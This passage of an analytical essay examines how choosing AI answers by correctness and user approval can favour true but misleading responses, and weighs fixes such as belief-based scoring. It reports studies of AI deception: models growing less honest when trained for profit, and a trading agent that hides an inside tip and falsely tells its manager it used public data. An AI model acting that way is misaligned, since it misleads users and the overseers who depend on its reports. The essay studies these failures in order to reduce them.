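| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game may be too favourable, though, since that game reduced accuracy far more here than in the 2024 experiment. Kim and Lee note that their version of the game did not let the prover reason before writing its proof. They used small models from 2023 and 2024, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-1.5B.

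They also did not test the rewritten solutions on people. The translator made the solutions shorter and more structured, but it keeps the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, so about 43% of its rewrites in this test presented a wrong answer. A clearer layout could help readers notice the error or make the wrong answer more convincing.

Better presentation alone may not expose wrong answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measured how well models' explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Across seven models and five benchmarks, larger models and further training improved accuracy but did not make errors easier to detect. Rephrasing the explanations didn't help, and neither did matching their expressed confidence to the chance of being right.

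In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict a student's exam result or a person's income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People who saw explanations tended to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their decisions were no more accurate overall.

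### Selecting from a fixed generator

Training caused the loss and recovery of readability in these experiments, whereas selection can only choose among the solutions that a fixed generator writes. If a verifier checks only the final answer and the system breaks ties at random, selection doesn't change the share of correct solutions that are readable. As with framing, it can still change the readable share of all the solutions the user sees if wrong solutions are easier or harder to follow than correct ones.

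A language model that scores the full solution might favour readable candidates. The 2024 game suggests that solutions a small model can check are often easier for people to check too, so a small verifier could select for readability better than a large one. Kirchner and colleagues didn't measure readability before and after selection, but they did run one best-of-n test, using batches in which half the solutions were right. Verifiers from later rounds gave the top score to a right solution more often. The provers had also changed between rounds, so we can't attribute the gain to the verifier alone.

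A system could also combine selection and rewriting by choosing the candidate most likely to be correct and then having a translator make it readable. The user would read a text that the verifier had never scored. In mathematics, comparing final answers catches most substantive changes. For the drug question, however, a rewrite could keep the conclusion that the drug lowers the risk of stroke but drop the sentence about bleeding. This rewrite would pass the translator's faithfulness test, so the developer would have to check it as well.

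## When user approval chooses among the true answers

When several candidates pass a correctness check, choosing among them by predicted approval rewards whatever pleases people, which can include leaving out bad news. A developer might reasonably choose this tie-break because every remaining answer is correct and users may as well get the one they like best.

### Three ways to choose

Suppose 30% of the passing candidates are pleasing but misleading truths, like the claim that the drug halves the risk of stroke, and the rest are candid. A random tie-break returns a misleading truth 30% of the time, however many candidates pass. If approval always ranks misleading truths first, the system returns one whenever the batch contains one. With k passing candidates, the chance of that is

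1 − 0.7ᵏ.

The last column of the table shows a weaker preference, where the tie-break is twice as likely to pick any given misleading truth as any given candid answer.

| Passing candidates | Random tie-break | Approval always prefers misleading truths | Approval prefers them two to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 41% |
| 16 | 30% | 99.7% | 45% |

With the two-to-one preference, the share of misleading truths never rises above 46%. Real approval scores probably fall between these cases. If the scores of both kinds of answer follow bell curves with the same spread, even a slightly higher average score for misleading truths would bring their share close to 100% as the batch grows, though the batch might have to be very large.

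User approval can also favor candid answers. If users always preferred them, choosing among four passing candidates would produce a true but misleading answer only 0.8% of the time. The direction of the preference may differ between questions, as it did with the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested.

A more accurate generator produces more passing answers for the tie-break to select from. Suppose there are eight candidates and the approval score always prefers answers that are true but misleading. Such answers make up 47% of returned answers if 20% of candidates pass, 73% if 50% pass, and 92% if 90% pass. The proportion of passing answers that are misleading is the same in all three cases.

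A developer could instead add the two scores together:

total = c + λa,

where c is correctness, a is predicted approval between 0 and 1, and λ is the weight on approval. The table applies this to the four answers about the drug, with invented approval scores.

| Candidate | Correctness | Approval | Total with λ = 0.5 | Total with λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prevents most strokes, no serious side effects | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 5.4 |
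| B: halves the risk | 1 | 0.7 | 1.35 | 5.2 |
| C: gives the real risks and the bleeding | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 4.0 |
| D: may help some people | 1 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 2.2 |

With a pass/fail correctness score and λ below 1, no wrong answer can outrank a right one, so the sum selects the same answer as using approval to break ties among the right answers. Here, both select B. The false answer A is selected only when λ exceeds 5.

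With a graded correctness score, the weighted sum gives approval more influence than a tie-break would. If C scored 0.99 for correctness and B scored 0.96, they wouldn't be tied, so C would win under the tie-break rule. Under the weighted sum, B wins if λ exceeds 0.15, because B's 0.2 lead in approval, multiplied by λ, is then larger than C's 0.03 lead in correctness.

### When ratings choose the system

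User approval can also affect which answers are selected through developers' choices about the system. Suppose every tie-break is random, but a developer tries several verifiers and keeps the one whose selected answers get the best ratings. The developer is then running a slower best-of-n selection by approval, with whole systems as the candidates.

Suppose one verifier treats candid and misleading true answers alike, and 30% of the answers it returns are misleading. A second verifier wrongly rejects some of the longer, candid answers, so 40% of its returned answers are misleading. If users rate misleading true answers half a point higher on a five-point scale, the second verifier's average rating is 0.05 points higher. With a standard deviation of one point between individual ratings, about 3,200 ratings per verifier would make that difference twice its standard error. The developer would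 see a small, reliable improvement in ratings and might never learn that it came from returning more misleading answers.

The same can happen with a verifier's pass mark. If a lower mark lets through wrong answers that users like and cannot check, the lower mark will get higher ratings. If user approval breaks ties, larger batches will also get higher ratings because they produce more pleasing answers.

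This route has a smaller effect than using approval to break ties, because approval can select only among the systems the developer tries. In the example, it raises the share of true but misleading answers from 30% to 40%, while the tie-break raises it to 99.7%. But the change applies to every user, including those whose questions nobody rated. A developer can avoid this by choosing the verifier, pass mark and batch size on a test set with known correct answers and a list of the facts each answer should contain.

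### The displacement argument

There is a general argument that banning false statements may only move the harm elsewhere. It has four premises:

1. Training or selection favours whatever achieves some result, such as a sale or a high rating, and misleading users helps to achieve it.
2. A ban on falsehoods leaves other ways to mislead, including selective facts, stories, emotional appeals and hints.
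3. The same training or selection then favours these other ways more strongly, so a ban that removes most methods need not remove most of the harm.
4. Users who come across fewer falsehoods trust the system more, which makes the remaining methods more effective.

Chess illustrates the third premise. Suppose a program far stronger than ordinary players learns to play under a rule that it may never give checkmate with its queen. An ordinary player will still lose almost every game, but in a different way. The rule would matter only to an opponent nearly as good as the program.

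A ban on lies could even leave users worse off, although it gives the system no new ways to mislead them. Without a ban, the system may choose lies over subtler methods because lies are quick. But lies may also be easy to notice, and people who catch a few become wary. With no lies to catch, they might stay trusting while the system misleads them in subtler ways.

Best-of-n selection can produce displacement without any learning. Suppose 30% of a generator's answers are false, 20% are true but misleading, and 50% are candid. Suppose also that ranking by predicted approval always puts the false answers first and the candid ones last. The table shows what users receive when the system draws eight candidates.

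| How the system chooses | False | Misleading truth | Candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| By approval | 94% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Perfect check for falsehoods, then approval | 0% | 83% | 17% |
| Perfect check for falsehoods, then at random | 0% | 29% | 71% |

Adding a perfect check to selection by approval removes every false answer, but the share of users who get a misleading answer falls only from 99.6% to 83%. Choosing at random among the answers that pass the check, instead of by approval, lowers the share to 29%.

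### Whether anything gains from misleading the user

A random tie-break removes the argument's first premise. The chance of returning each answer then depends only on the generator and the verifier, not on how the user will react. If people became twice as easy to persuade with the word "halves", the system would return B just as often. Misleading true answers still get through, but there is no pressure towards them for the check to displace.

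Breaking ties at random removes the pressure toward user approval only from the selection step. The pressure can still come from elsewhere if a developer trained the generator to win approval or tunes the verifier using ratings. Retraining the generator on the answers that users rated highly would also reintroduce the pressure, even if each of those answers had won a random tie-break.

Training for a result that depends on another party's reaction seems to produce such pressure. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller a minimum, and in some rounds only one side knew the other's limit. When the researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, it got better deals and became less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together,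 the deals favoured the seller and the total gains from trade fell.

The untrained models often misled too. A language-model judge rated the better-informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. The averages for five models ranged from 1.01 to 1.26, although an average near 1 could also come from a mix of outright lies and withheld information.

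But this did not help them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides and only the seller knew both limits, the seller got 29% of the available gains, compared with 48% when both sides knew everything. The uninformed buyers made aggressive opening offers, while the informed sellers made less demanding ones and conceded more. Models can therefore mislead without gaining from it, so evidence of misleading statements does not by itself establish the first premise.

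In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to shift a second model's position on debate topics. The reward depended only on how far the second model moved, not on whether the arguments were true. The small model became much more persuasive, comparable to far larger models, and its advantage carried over to listeners it had not trained against.

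### How much the other methods can do

The second and third premises depend on how well people can be misled without falsehoods. In the land negotiation run by Rogers and colleagues, true but misleading replies worked nearly as well as lies. But when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories truthfully, its arguments were roughly two-thirds less persuasive. A persuader with a weak case seems to rely substantially on falsehoods.

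The results of *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, also suggest that checks matter more in some fields than in others. An inducement to deceive raised the rate of deception in all ten fields tested. The rate reached 74.3% in medicine and life sciences, 72.8% in law and government, and 72.7% in finance and management, but only 37.2% in software engineering. One possible reason is that a test can expose a false claim about code, while detecting a selective account of a medical decision may require reconstructing the evidence behind it. But the fields differ in other ways, and the rate was 71.9% in AI and computer science, where much of the work can also be tested.

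On the fourth premise, some evidence suggests that removing falsehoods raises trust. Do and Geyer found this in an experiment with biographies, even when marks in the text showed that something was missing. It is less clear whether the extra trust makes people easier to mislead with true statements. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes simulated customers who check a company's claims less often when they trust its AI agent more. The researchers built that behaviour into the customers, so the simulation cannot confirm that trust reduces checking.

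In the example with eight candidates, suppose every misleading answer does equal harm to anyone who believes it. If approval breaks the ties, the check leaves users worse off once the added trust makes them 1.2 times as likely to believe a misleading answer, for instance 72% instead of 60%. If the system instead picks at random, both before the check is added and among the answers that pass it, users would have to become 1.75 times as likely to believe a misleading answer. That would be impossible if 60% of users already believed misleading answers, because 1.75 times 60% is 105%.

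Economic theory does not settle the direction either. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) compares persuaders who must back their messages with evidence to persuaders who can say anything. The evidence requirement can help or hurt the persuader, depending on what the persuader and the listeners want. It can help because listeners have reason to believe a message that must be true, but would ignore the same message from someone free to lie.

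### Asking the assistant whether it misled

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposes truthfulness amplification, a way to get more protection from a ban on falsehoods. A user who suspects that a true answer was misleading can ask the system follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would significantly change the user's mind.

The method turns a misleading impression into a checkable claim. Candidate B, which leaves out the bleeding, contains no false statement. But if the user asks whether any serious risk might change their decision, the answer "No" is false, and a fact-checker with the right evidence can reject it. A system that samples several replies to that question would discard that answer and return a reply that mentions the bleeding, if the generator writes one.

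Another suggested question is whether an independent auditing firm would judge the last few minutes of conversation misleading. If the firm had a public record of past judgements, the question would usually have one clearly true answer. The system would not need to report its own motives, and nobody would need to audit every conversation.

*Truthful AI* sets out several conditions for this to work. The system must know enough to answer many kinds of follow-up question and be willing to do so. It must rarely state avoidable falsehoods and never lie to cover up an earlier failure. Users must also distrust any system that refuses to answer.

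Follow-up questions also help only the users who ask them. If one user in ten asks and the reply corrects the false belief 80% of the time, the share of users left misled falls from 30% to 27.6%. The users who most need the correction may be the least likely to ask, since an answer that misleads them gives them no reason for suspicion. A broad question about risks helps someone who has never heard of the bleeding, but the user still has to know which beliefs matter enough to ask about.

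Questions about the system itself are harder to check. *Truthful AI* gives the example "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?" Best-of-n selection makes the answer even less useful. If the system breaks ties at random, "No" can be true even though the earlier statement misled the user. When it breaks ties by approval, the generator normally has no record of the discarded candidates or of the score used to choose among them, so it cannot know the true answer. A question about the drug avoids both problems.

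The available tests concern AI agents that have something to hide, which is a harder case than an ordinary assistant. In a transcript from *When Agents Collude* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B trades shares after receiving an inside tip. When its manager asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand, it replies, without mentioning the tip, that it relied "solely on the publicly available market data". This single example from a small, old model partly supports the proposal. The first report had mainly left the tip out, but the reply to the direct question contains a falsehood that a checker with the agent's records could catch.

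The wording of a follow-up question can strongly affect test results. In a similar trading task, Shkolnikov varied whether the manager already knew about the tip and measured how much this changed two models' preference for an answer that concealed it. With positively worded questions, such as whether inside information had reached the model, the manager's knowledge changed that preference by 59 percentage points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. With negatively worded questions, the changes were only 8 and 1 points. A developer who tested only one wording could badly misjudge how reliable the answers are.

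### When silence counts as bad news

Users might not need to ask if they drew the right conclusion from what an answer leaves out. Economists have studied this since 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a paper on it. In their theory, a sender can withhold a fact but cannot lie about it, and a sceptical receiver takes silence as a sign of bad news.

Suppose four drugs cause 0, 1, 2 and 3 serious bleeds per 10,000 users. Each drug has a different maker, which knows its drug's rate and can either publish it or say nothing. Each maker wants its drug to look safe. Buyers know the four rates but not which drug has which.

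| What buyers assume about a silent maker | Makers that gain by publishing | Makers still silent |
|---|---|---|
| The average of all four, 1.5 | 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 |
| The average of 2 and 3, 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| The worst rate, 3 | None | 3 |

Buyers end up knowing every rate, although no law requires anyone to publish it. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for assistants, a ban on falsehoods would be enough, because users would infer that the bleeding was serious if an assistant left it out.

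Unravelling can fail if publishing is costly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces this explanation to work from the early 1980s. If publishing costs a maker as much as having a rate 1.2 bleeds higher would, the maker with a rate of 2 does better by staying silent, even if buyers then assume the worst. For an assistant selected by factual accuracy, each extra claim carries a similar disadvantage, because the verifier may wrongly reject it and discard the whole answer.

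It can also fail when the sender may not know the fact, because buyers then can't tell ignorance from concealment. Suppose half of makers have never measured their rates. Makers with rates of 2 and 3 can then hide among those that don't know, and the average rate among silent makers is about 1.8. If 90% of makers know their rates, the only ones among them that stay silent are those with a rate of 3, and the average rises to about 2.5. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) states that silence is stronger evidence of concealment when the sender is more likely to be informed. An assistant often doesn't know the fact, so its silence is weak evidence that it is concealing something.

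Bertomeu and colleagues combine both explanations by giving each sender a private cost of disclosure. A fixed cost reproduces the first case, and a cost that is either zero or infinite reproduces the second. If P is the value that receivers assign to a silent sender, x the true value and c the cost, then

P = E[x | x < P + c].

The value assigned to silence must equal the average value of the senders who choose it. Even when disclosure is costly, every sender will disclose if extremely bad values are common enough, because silence then looks more damaging than the cost. The model also fits company earnings forecasts, in which managers volunteer much of the bad news that simpler theories predict they would hide.

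Two further conditions matter for assistants. First, the receiver has to know what the sender could have disclosed. Someone who has never heard that a drug can cause bleeding will not notice that an answer omits it. Second, the sender has to consider how receivers will interpret silence when choosing whether to stay silent. A random tie-break does not do this. If it omits the bleeding equally often whether the risk is large or small, users cannot infer the size of the risk from an omission, and their scepticism does not lead the system to say more.

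The developer also differs from the drug makers in fixing its selection rule in advance. Bayesian persuasion, the theory that Cheng and You build on, covers senders who commit to a rule before they know the facts. Suppose 30% of drugs are worth taking, every drug has one encouraging trial, and users take a drug if they think it at least 50% likely to be worthwhile. If a system mentions the trial for all the worthwhile drugs and for three in seven of the others, it mentions a trial for 60% of drugs. Half of these are worthwhile, so users take all the drugs mentioned. With full information, they would take only the 30% that are worthwhile. This works even if users know the rule exactly, so scepticism alone does not always protect people from selective disclosure.

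### How people and models treat silence

When predicted approval is used to choose among true answers, the result depends heavily on how sceptical the raters are. If raters mark down an answer about a drug for omitting side effects, predicted approval will favour the fuller answer, and selection will remove answers that are true but misleading. If the omission reassures them, predicted approval will favour the misleading answer.

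Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information to receivers and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld.

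Players in a laboratory can learn the hidden information after each round and adjust, but assistant users seldom get that feedback. A person who reads that a drug halves the risk of stroke may never find out what the answer left out. A VoxEU column on disclosure research concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company withholds information. A developer who uses approval scores could do the equivalent by showing raters the omitted facts before they rate an answer.

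*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested displacement directly by having one language model describe a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts. The receiver could check half of them, but it had a limited number of checks and each one reduced its payoff. The sender gained by making some facts look better than they were, lost a little for each claim, and faced a heavy penalty if a check exposed a lie.

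To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers ran one pair of models under three sets of rules, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver.

| Rules | What the sender did | Accuracy of the receiver's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| No checks and no cost for claims | Invented and exaggerated much more | Lowest |
| Limited, costly checks | Mixed invention, exaggeration and omission | Middle |
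| The receiver learns the truth about anything the sender mentions | Almost stopped inventing, and left out unfavourable facts | Highest |

The sender switched from falsehoods to omissions, as expected from the displacement argument. But the receiver's beliefs became more accurate, so the omissions did not undo the benefit of the checks. The result comes from a single pair of models, and the receiver was not a person whose trust might have grown over months of accurate answers. The sender also wrote its messages to win the game, so the experiment is better evidence about approval-driven systems than about random tie-breaks.

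The wider tournament, with five models in each role, gives mixed evidence on how receivers treat omitted information. Gemini 3 Flash omitted the most, 52% of the information in the smaller game and 77% in the larger one, weighted by its importance to the sender. It was one of the two least successful senders, which Mahmud and colleagues attribute to receivers becoming more pessimistic and sceptical. But its messages also scored about 1 out of 5 for how convincing they were, while every other model scored at least 3.7, so poor arguments may explain part of the result.

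The receivers' estimates suggest that they penalised senders only slightly for leaving facts out. In the smaller game, they guessed a little below average for the omitted facts. In the larger game, the guesses of Kimi K2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini were almost exactly average, although senders there omitted half or more of the information. Because every claim had a cost, senders left out some facts for innocent reasons, and receivers would have been wrong to assume the worst. But senders had a reason to omit bad news first, so guessing average was probably too generous. An approval score from a model that treats omissions this way would do little to favour the answer that mentions the bleeding.

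## Selecting by what the reader comes to believe

A true response can still harm readers by leaving them with a false belief, so a selector could score candidates by what readers believe after reading them. This score comes from questioning readers after they have read a candidate and comparing their answers with the truth. Predicted approval reflects the false belief only when raters happen to notice what the response left out.

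### Scoring a belief

Each candidate goes to its own readers, who may be people or language models. After reading it, they estimate how likely certain statements are to be true. The system returns the candidate whose readers come closest to the truth. The developer writes the statements beforehand, without looking at the candidates, because statements based on B, the answer that the drug halves the risk of stroke, might be only about strokes, and B's readers would do well.

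A standard way to measure closeness is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the reader gives to a statement, and o is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. In the drug example, the test statement could be that the drug causes serious bleeds more often than it prevents strokes. This is true, because among 10,000 users it causes three bleeds and prevents one stroke. The readers' probabilities in the table are invented.

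| What the reader has read | Probability given to the statement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 0.49 |
| A: prevents most strokes, no serious side effects | 5% | 0.9025 |
| B: halves the risk | 10% | 0.81 |
| C: gives the real risks and the bleeding | 95% | 0.0025 |
| D: may help some people | 30% | 0.49 |

The system returns C. If the generator had not written C, the system would return D, which is useless but harmless. People who read B do worse than people who have read nothing, and this comparison distinguishes a misleading answer from an uninformative one.

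Because the difference is squared, a reader gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a statement has a chance q of being true, a reader who says p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. The plain difference between p and o would reward exaggeration. If the true chance is 70%, a reader who says 100% can expect a difference of 0.30, while one who says 70% can expect 0.42. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that even perfect forecasts score about 0.25 when the chances are near 50%, so scores are comparable only between candidates tested on the same questions.

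A belief score can't replace the check for false statements. A response that falsely claims the drug causes serious bleeding in half of all patients might raise readers' confidence in the test statement to 99% and beat C. The belief score works better as a tie-break among candidates that pass the correctness check. It can also detect faults that a list of required facts would miss. A version of C that mentions the bleeding only in its last clause contains every required fact, but its readers may still get the question wrong.

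A developer could instead ask a model whether an answer is misleading, but models are still poor at spotting omissions. On *RCMN* (2026), a benchmark of misleading public messages, Claude Fable 5 was the best of five models at recognising omission or selective presentation. Its F1 score was 0.46 out of 1 for these cases and 0.63 for fabricated or altered content. F1 combines the share of cases a model caught with the share of its labels that were right.

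Measuring beliefs also fits what people mean by deception. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models hold conversations, such as one in which a seller describes a house to a buyer. The gap between the listener's beliefs and the facts matched human judgements of deception better than any other measure they tried, including a count of false statements. Training to reduce deception then cut it by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. The listeners were also language models, so the result does not show that people would be better informed.

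### Answers that support good forecasts

The idea of rewarding a model for its readers' beliefs goes back at least to Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its answers can make calibrated forecasts. For example, of the things these readers think 70% likely, about 70% should be true. The reward is

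R = log f(x, z, y),

where f is the probability that a reader of answer z gives to y, the right response to question x. In the drug example, R would be about −2.3 after B and −0.05 after C.

Like the Brier score, this reward is best on average when the reader's forecast equals the true chance. But it falls to minus infinity if a reader gives the truth no chance, so one stubborn reader could cause a good candidate to be rejected. When added to a correctness score, it can also favour an answer that is certainly wrong over one that may be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) considers a model that earns a point for a right answer and a second reward for stating its confidence honestly. With the Brier score, the expected total is p² when the chance of being right is p, so answers more likely to be right always earn more on average. With the log score, an answer with an even chance of being right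 earns about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong and labelled as such.

Band and colleagues first sampled many answers to each prompt and had another model summarise them, stating confidence in each claim according to how often it appeared. They trained Llama 2 7B to write like these summaries, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that helped a simulated reader forecast the right response to a trivia question.

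People who read the resulting answers made forecasts that were significantly better calibrated than, and at least as accurate as, those of people who read answers from a model trained only for factual accuracy. The improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions in tests with simulated readers, and to biographies in a separate check of individual claims.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about selective disclosure. Band and colleagues made each prompt by rewriting the test question as a request for a paragraph, so the prompt indicated roughly what the reader would have to answer. Someone who asks whether a drug prevents strokes gives no such hint that they may also need to know about bleeding. The researchers attribute some of the accuracy on biographies to less precise claims.

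Later methods mostly went back to scoring the text. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to attach a confidence score to each sentence of a long answer, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adjusts the wording of confidence after the model has answered. Neither would correct candidate B, because a sentence like "I am 99% sure that it halves the risk of stroke" can be perfectly calibrated without mentioning the bleeding.

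### Ratings given after the consequences

Another approach is to ask users for approval later, once they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. Four of the five researchers also worked on *Machine Bullshit*, whose project page presents the method as a remedy for the problems reported in that paper.

The shop is much like the one in that study, but the rating comes later in RLHS. In ordinary training, the rater judges the conversation as soon as it ends. In RLHS, a language model simulates what the customer buys and whether it has the feature the customer wanted before the rater judges the conversation. The simulated outcome depends on the product, not on the assistant's description, so raising the customer's hopes no longer improves the rating.

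Liang and colleagues scored the customer's benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, the benefit was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In simulation, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings reached a satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit fell to −0.71. When it was trained on delayed ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and the benefit was 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the small model itself simulated the outcomes.

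The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Customers were about equally happy with both assistants until they found out what they had bought. But the assistant trained on immediate ratings also made false claims about products, and these measures don't distinguish harm caused by false claims from harm caused by misleading truths. Customers learned only whether the product met the requirement they already had in mind.

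The rater would learn much less from a single outcome in the case of the drug. Of 10,000 people who take it for a year, at most four have a stroke or a serious bleed. A simulation of one patient would nearly always show neither, so the rater would have no reason to prefer C to B. The rater would need to see the outcomes for all 10,000 people, which would give them the same information as reading candidate C.

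### Selecting text by what readers get right

Some recent systems use readers' answers or decisions to choose what a model learns to write. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. People read a short text and used a model's hints about it to decide whether a person or an AI had written the text.

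Hints can mislead here without containing anything false. In one AI-written post, the writer is "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. A hint could accurately mention either the neatly balanced emotions, which suggest an AI, or the informal emotional words, which suggest a person. Hints from ordinary methods suggested AI authorship for fewer than 40% of the AI-written texts.

Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers and trained a small model to predict how people would decide after reading a text and a hint. They then trained Qwen 3.6 27B to write hints. The main reward was the log of the predicted chance that a reader would decide correctly. In a randomised test with 1,277 people, these hints led to much higher accuracy than the alternatives did.

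| Hints shown | Estimated human accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| From the untrained model | 51.2% |
| From a model trained on predicted decisions by simulated people | 55.2% |
| From a model trained on predicted decisions by real people | 63.8% |

Training on human preferences between hints also did at least eight points worse than training on real decisions. The method produced a similar gain when people guessed a US politician's party from a speech, raising accuracy from 50.7% without hints to 61.7% with them. However, the hints may have worked by signalling the answer, which helps only when the model is right, instead of teaching people to judge the text. After training, 81.4% of the hints for AI-written texts pointed towards AI authorship.

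Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, came closer to best-of-n selection. They generated several news articles about each scientific paper and used simulated readers to rank and filter them. The readers answered six questions before and after reading, and the score was the share of possible improvement they achieved:

g = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

A small model fine-tuned on the filtered articles then wrote new ones for people to read. The new articles had an average g of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for articles from the strongest automated baseline, and readers' accuracy afterward was 88.1% compared with 85.5%. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in raw improvement was not. The baseline was a different kind of system, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter.

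In an earlier test by Soós and colleagues, students answered 80% of questions correctly after reading a news article and 49% after reading a social media post about the same research. A belief score can therefore penalise short responses, which factual precision tends to favour. It also measures something that ordinary quality ratings miss, since none of the automatic measures Soós and colleagues compared, including a language model's ratings of accuracy and completeness, had a rank correlation above 0.3 with what people learned.

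*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) applies the same principle to a fixed generator. In a guessing game, a model has to give a clue to a point on a scale. It considers 32 clues, and its chance of using clue u for target s is proportional to

P(speaker writes u, given s) × P(listener guesses s, given u).

The second factor favours clues that lead the listener to the target. An assistant could weight its candidate answers in the same way, but most questions have many targets, unlike a guessing game, which has only one.

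### Which beliefs count

With only one test question, a belief score can reward a misleading truth. Suppose the generator writes a fifth answer, E: "It causes three times as many serious bleeds as the strokes it prevents." E is true but misleading, because it omits how rare the bleeds are. It may still convince readers of the test statement even more firmly than C does.

| True statement | Reader of C | Reader of E |
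|---|---|---|
| The drug causes more serious bleeds than it prevents strokes | 95%, score 0.0025 | 99%, score 0.0001 |
| It causes serious bleeding in fewer than 1 in 1,000 users a year | 95%, score 0.0025 | 20%, score 0.64 |

E wins on the first question alone, but C wins easily when both questions count. Adding questions helps, but someone still has to decide how much each one matters, because one statement can correct some beliefs and distort others.

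For example, an assistant might describe Steve as the kind of man who would wear slippers to a baseball game. Suppose this rightly raises readers' confidence that he cares little about appearances from 50% to 90%, but wrongly raises their suspicion that he is careless at work from 20% to 50%. The sum of the two Brier scores falls from 0.29 to 0.26, so the remark looks slightly helpful. But if the reader is thinking of hiring Steve and the second question counts double, the sum rises from 0.33 to 0.51.

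A rule that rejects any response that makes any of the reader's beliefs less accurate would exclude almost everything anyone could say about Steve, but requiring only an average improvement would let a persuader instill one false belief that benefits them as long as they also corrected several others.

The user's decision can narrow the choice. Someone deciding whether to take a drug needs to know its benefits and serious harms. But many requests involve no clear decision, and the assistant often doesn't know what the user will do with the answer. Soós and colleagues generated their questions from the paper's abstract, so the test would have missed anything the abstract left out. They also warn that writing for such a test could sacrifice nuance, uncertainty and scientific caution.

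Questions can also hint at the answer. Asking B's readers whether the drug causes more bleeds than it prevents strokes tells them that bleeding may be a problem, so they might answer 40% even if they would never have thought of bleeding on their own. Mixing in questions about harms the drug does not cause would reduce this effect, since readers could no longer assume that every harm mentioned is real. An open question, such as what worries them about the drug, would avoid it, but the answers are harder to score.

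### When a model stands in for the reader

Testing ten candidates on 20 people each would take 200 readings for one user's question. A practical system would therefore use simulated readers, but these can have information that real readers lack. A model that already has the information about the bleeding will answer correctly after reading B, so B will look harmless.

Shu and colleagues found that, with the original hints, a language model playing the part of a volunteer correctly identified the author 76.4% of the time, while people did so 51.3% of the time. Soós and colleagues found that a model told only to answer the questions was far too accurate and never said "I don't know".

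The simulated reader answered more like people when it wrote down what it remembered, answered from those notes alone, and gave a probability for each option, including "I don't know". The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its overall distribution of answers and people's fell from 4.95 to 0.02. But its predictions for individual topics still correlated only weakly with what people learned. A selector needs these predictions to be accurate because it compares candidate responses to one question at a time.

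Models also rank poorly in other tests. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 people who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The simulated readers changed their minds more often than people did, but by less, and all six models failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. As with other graded scores, such errors matter more when selecting from large batches.

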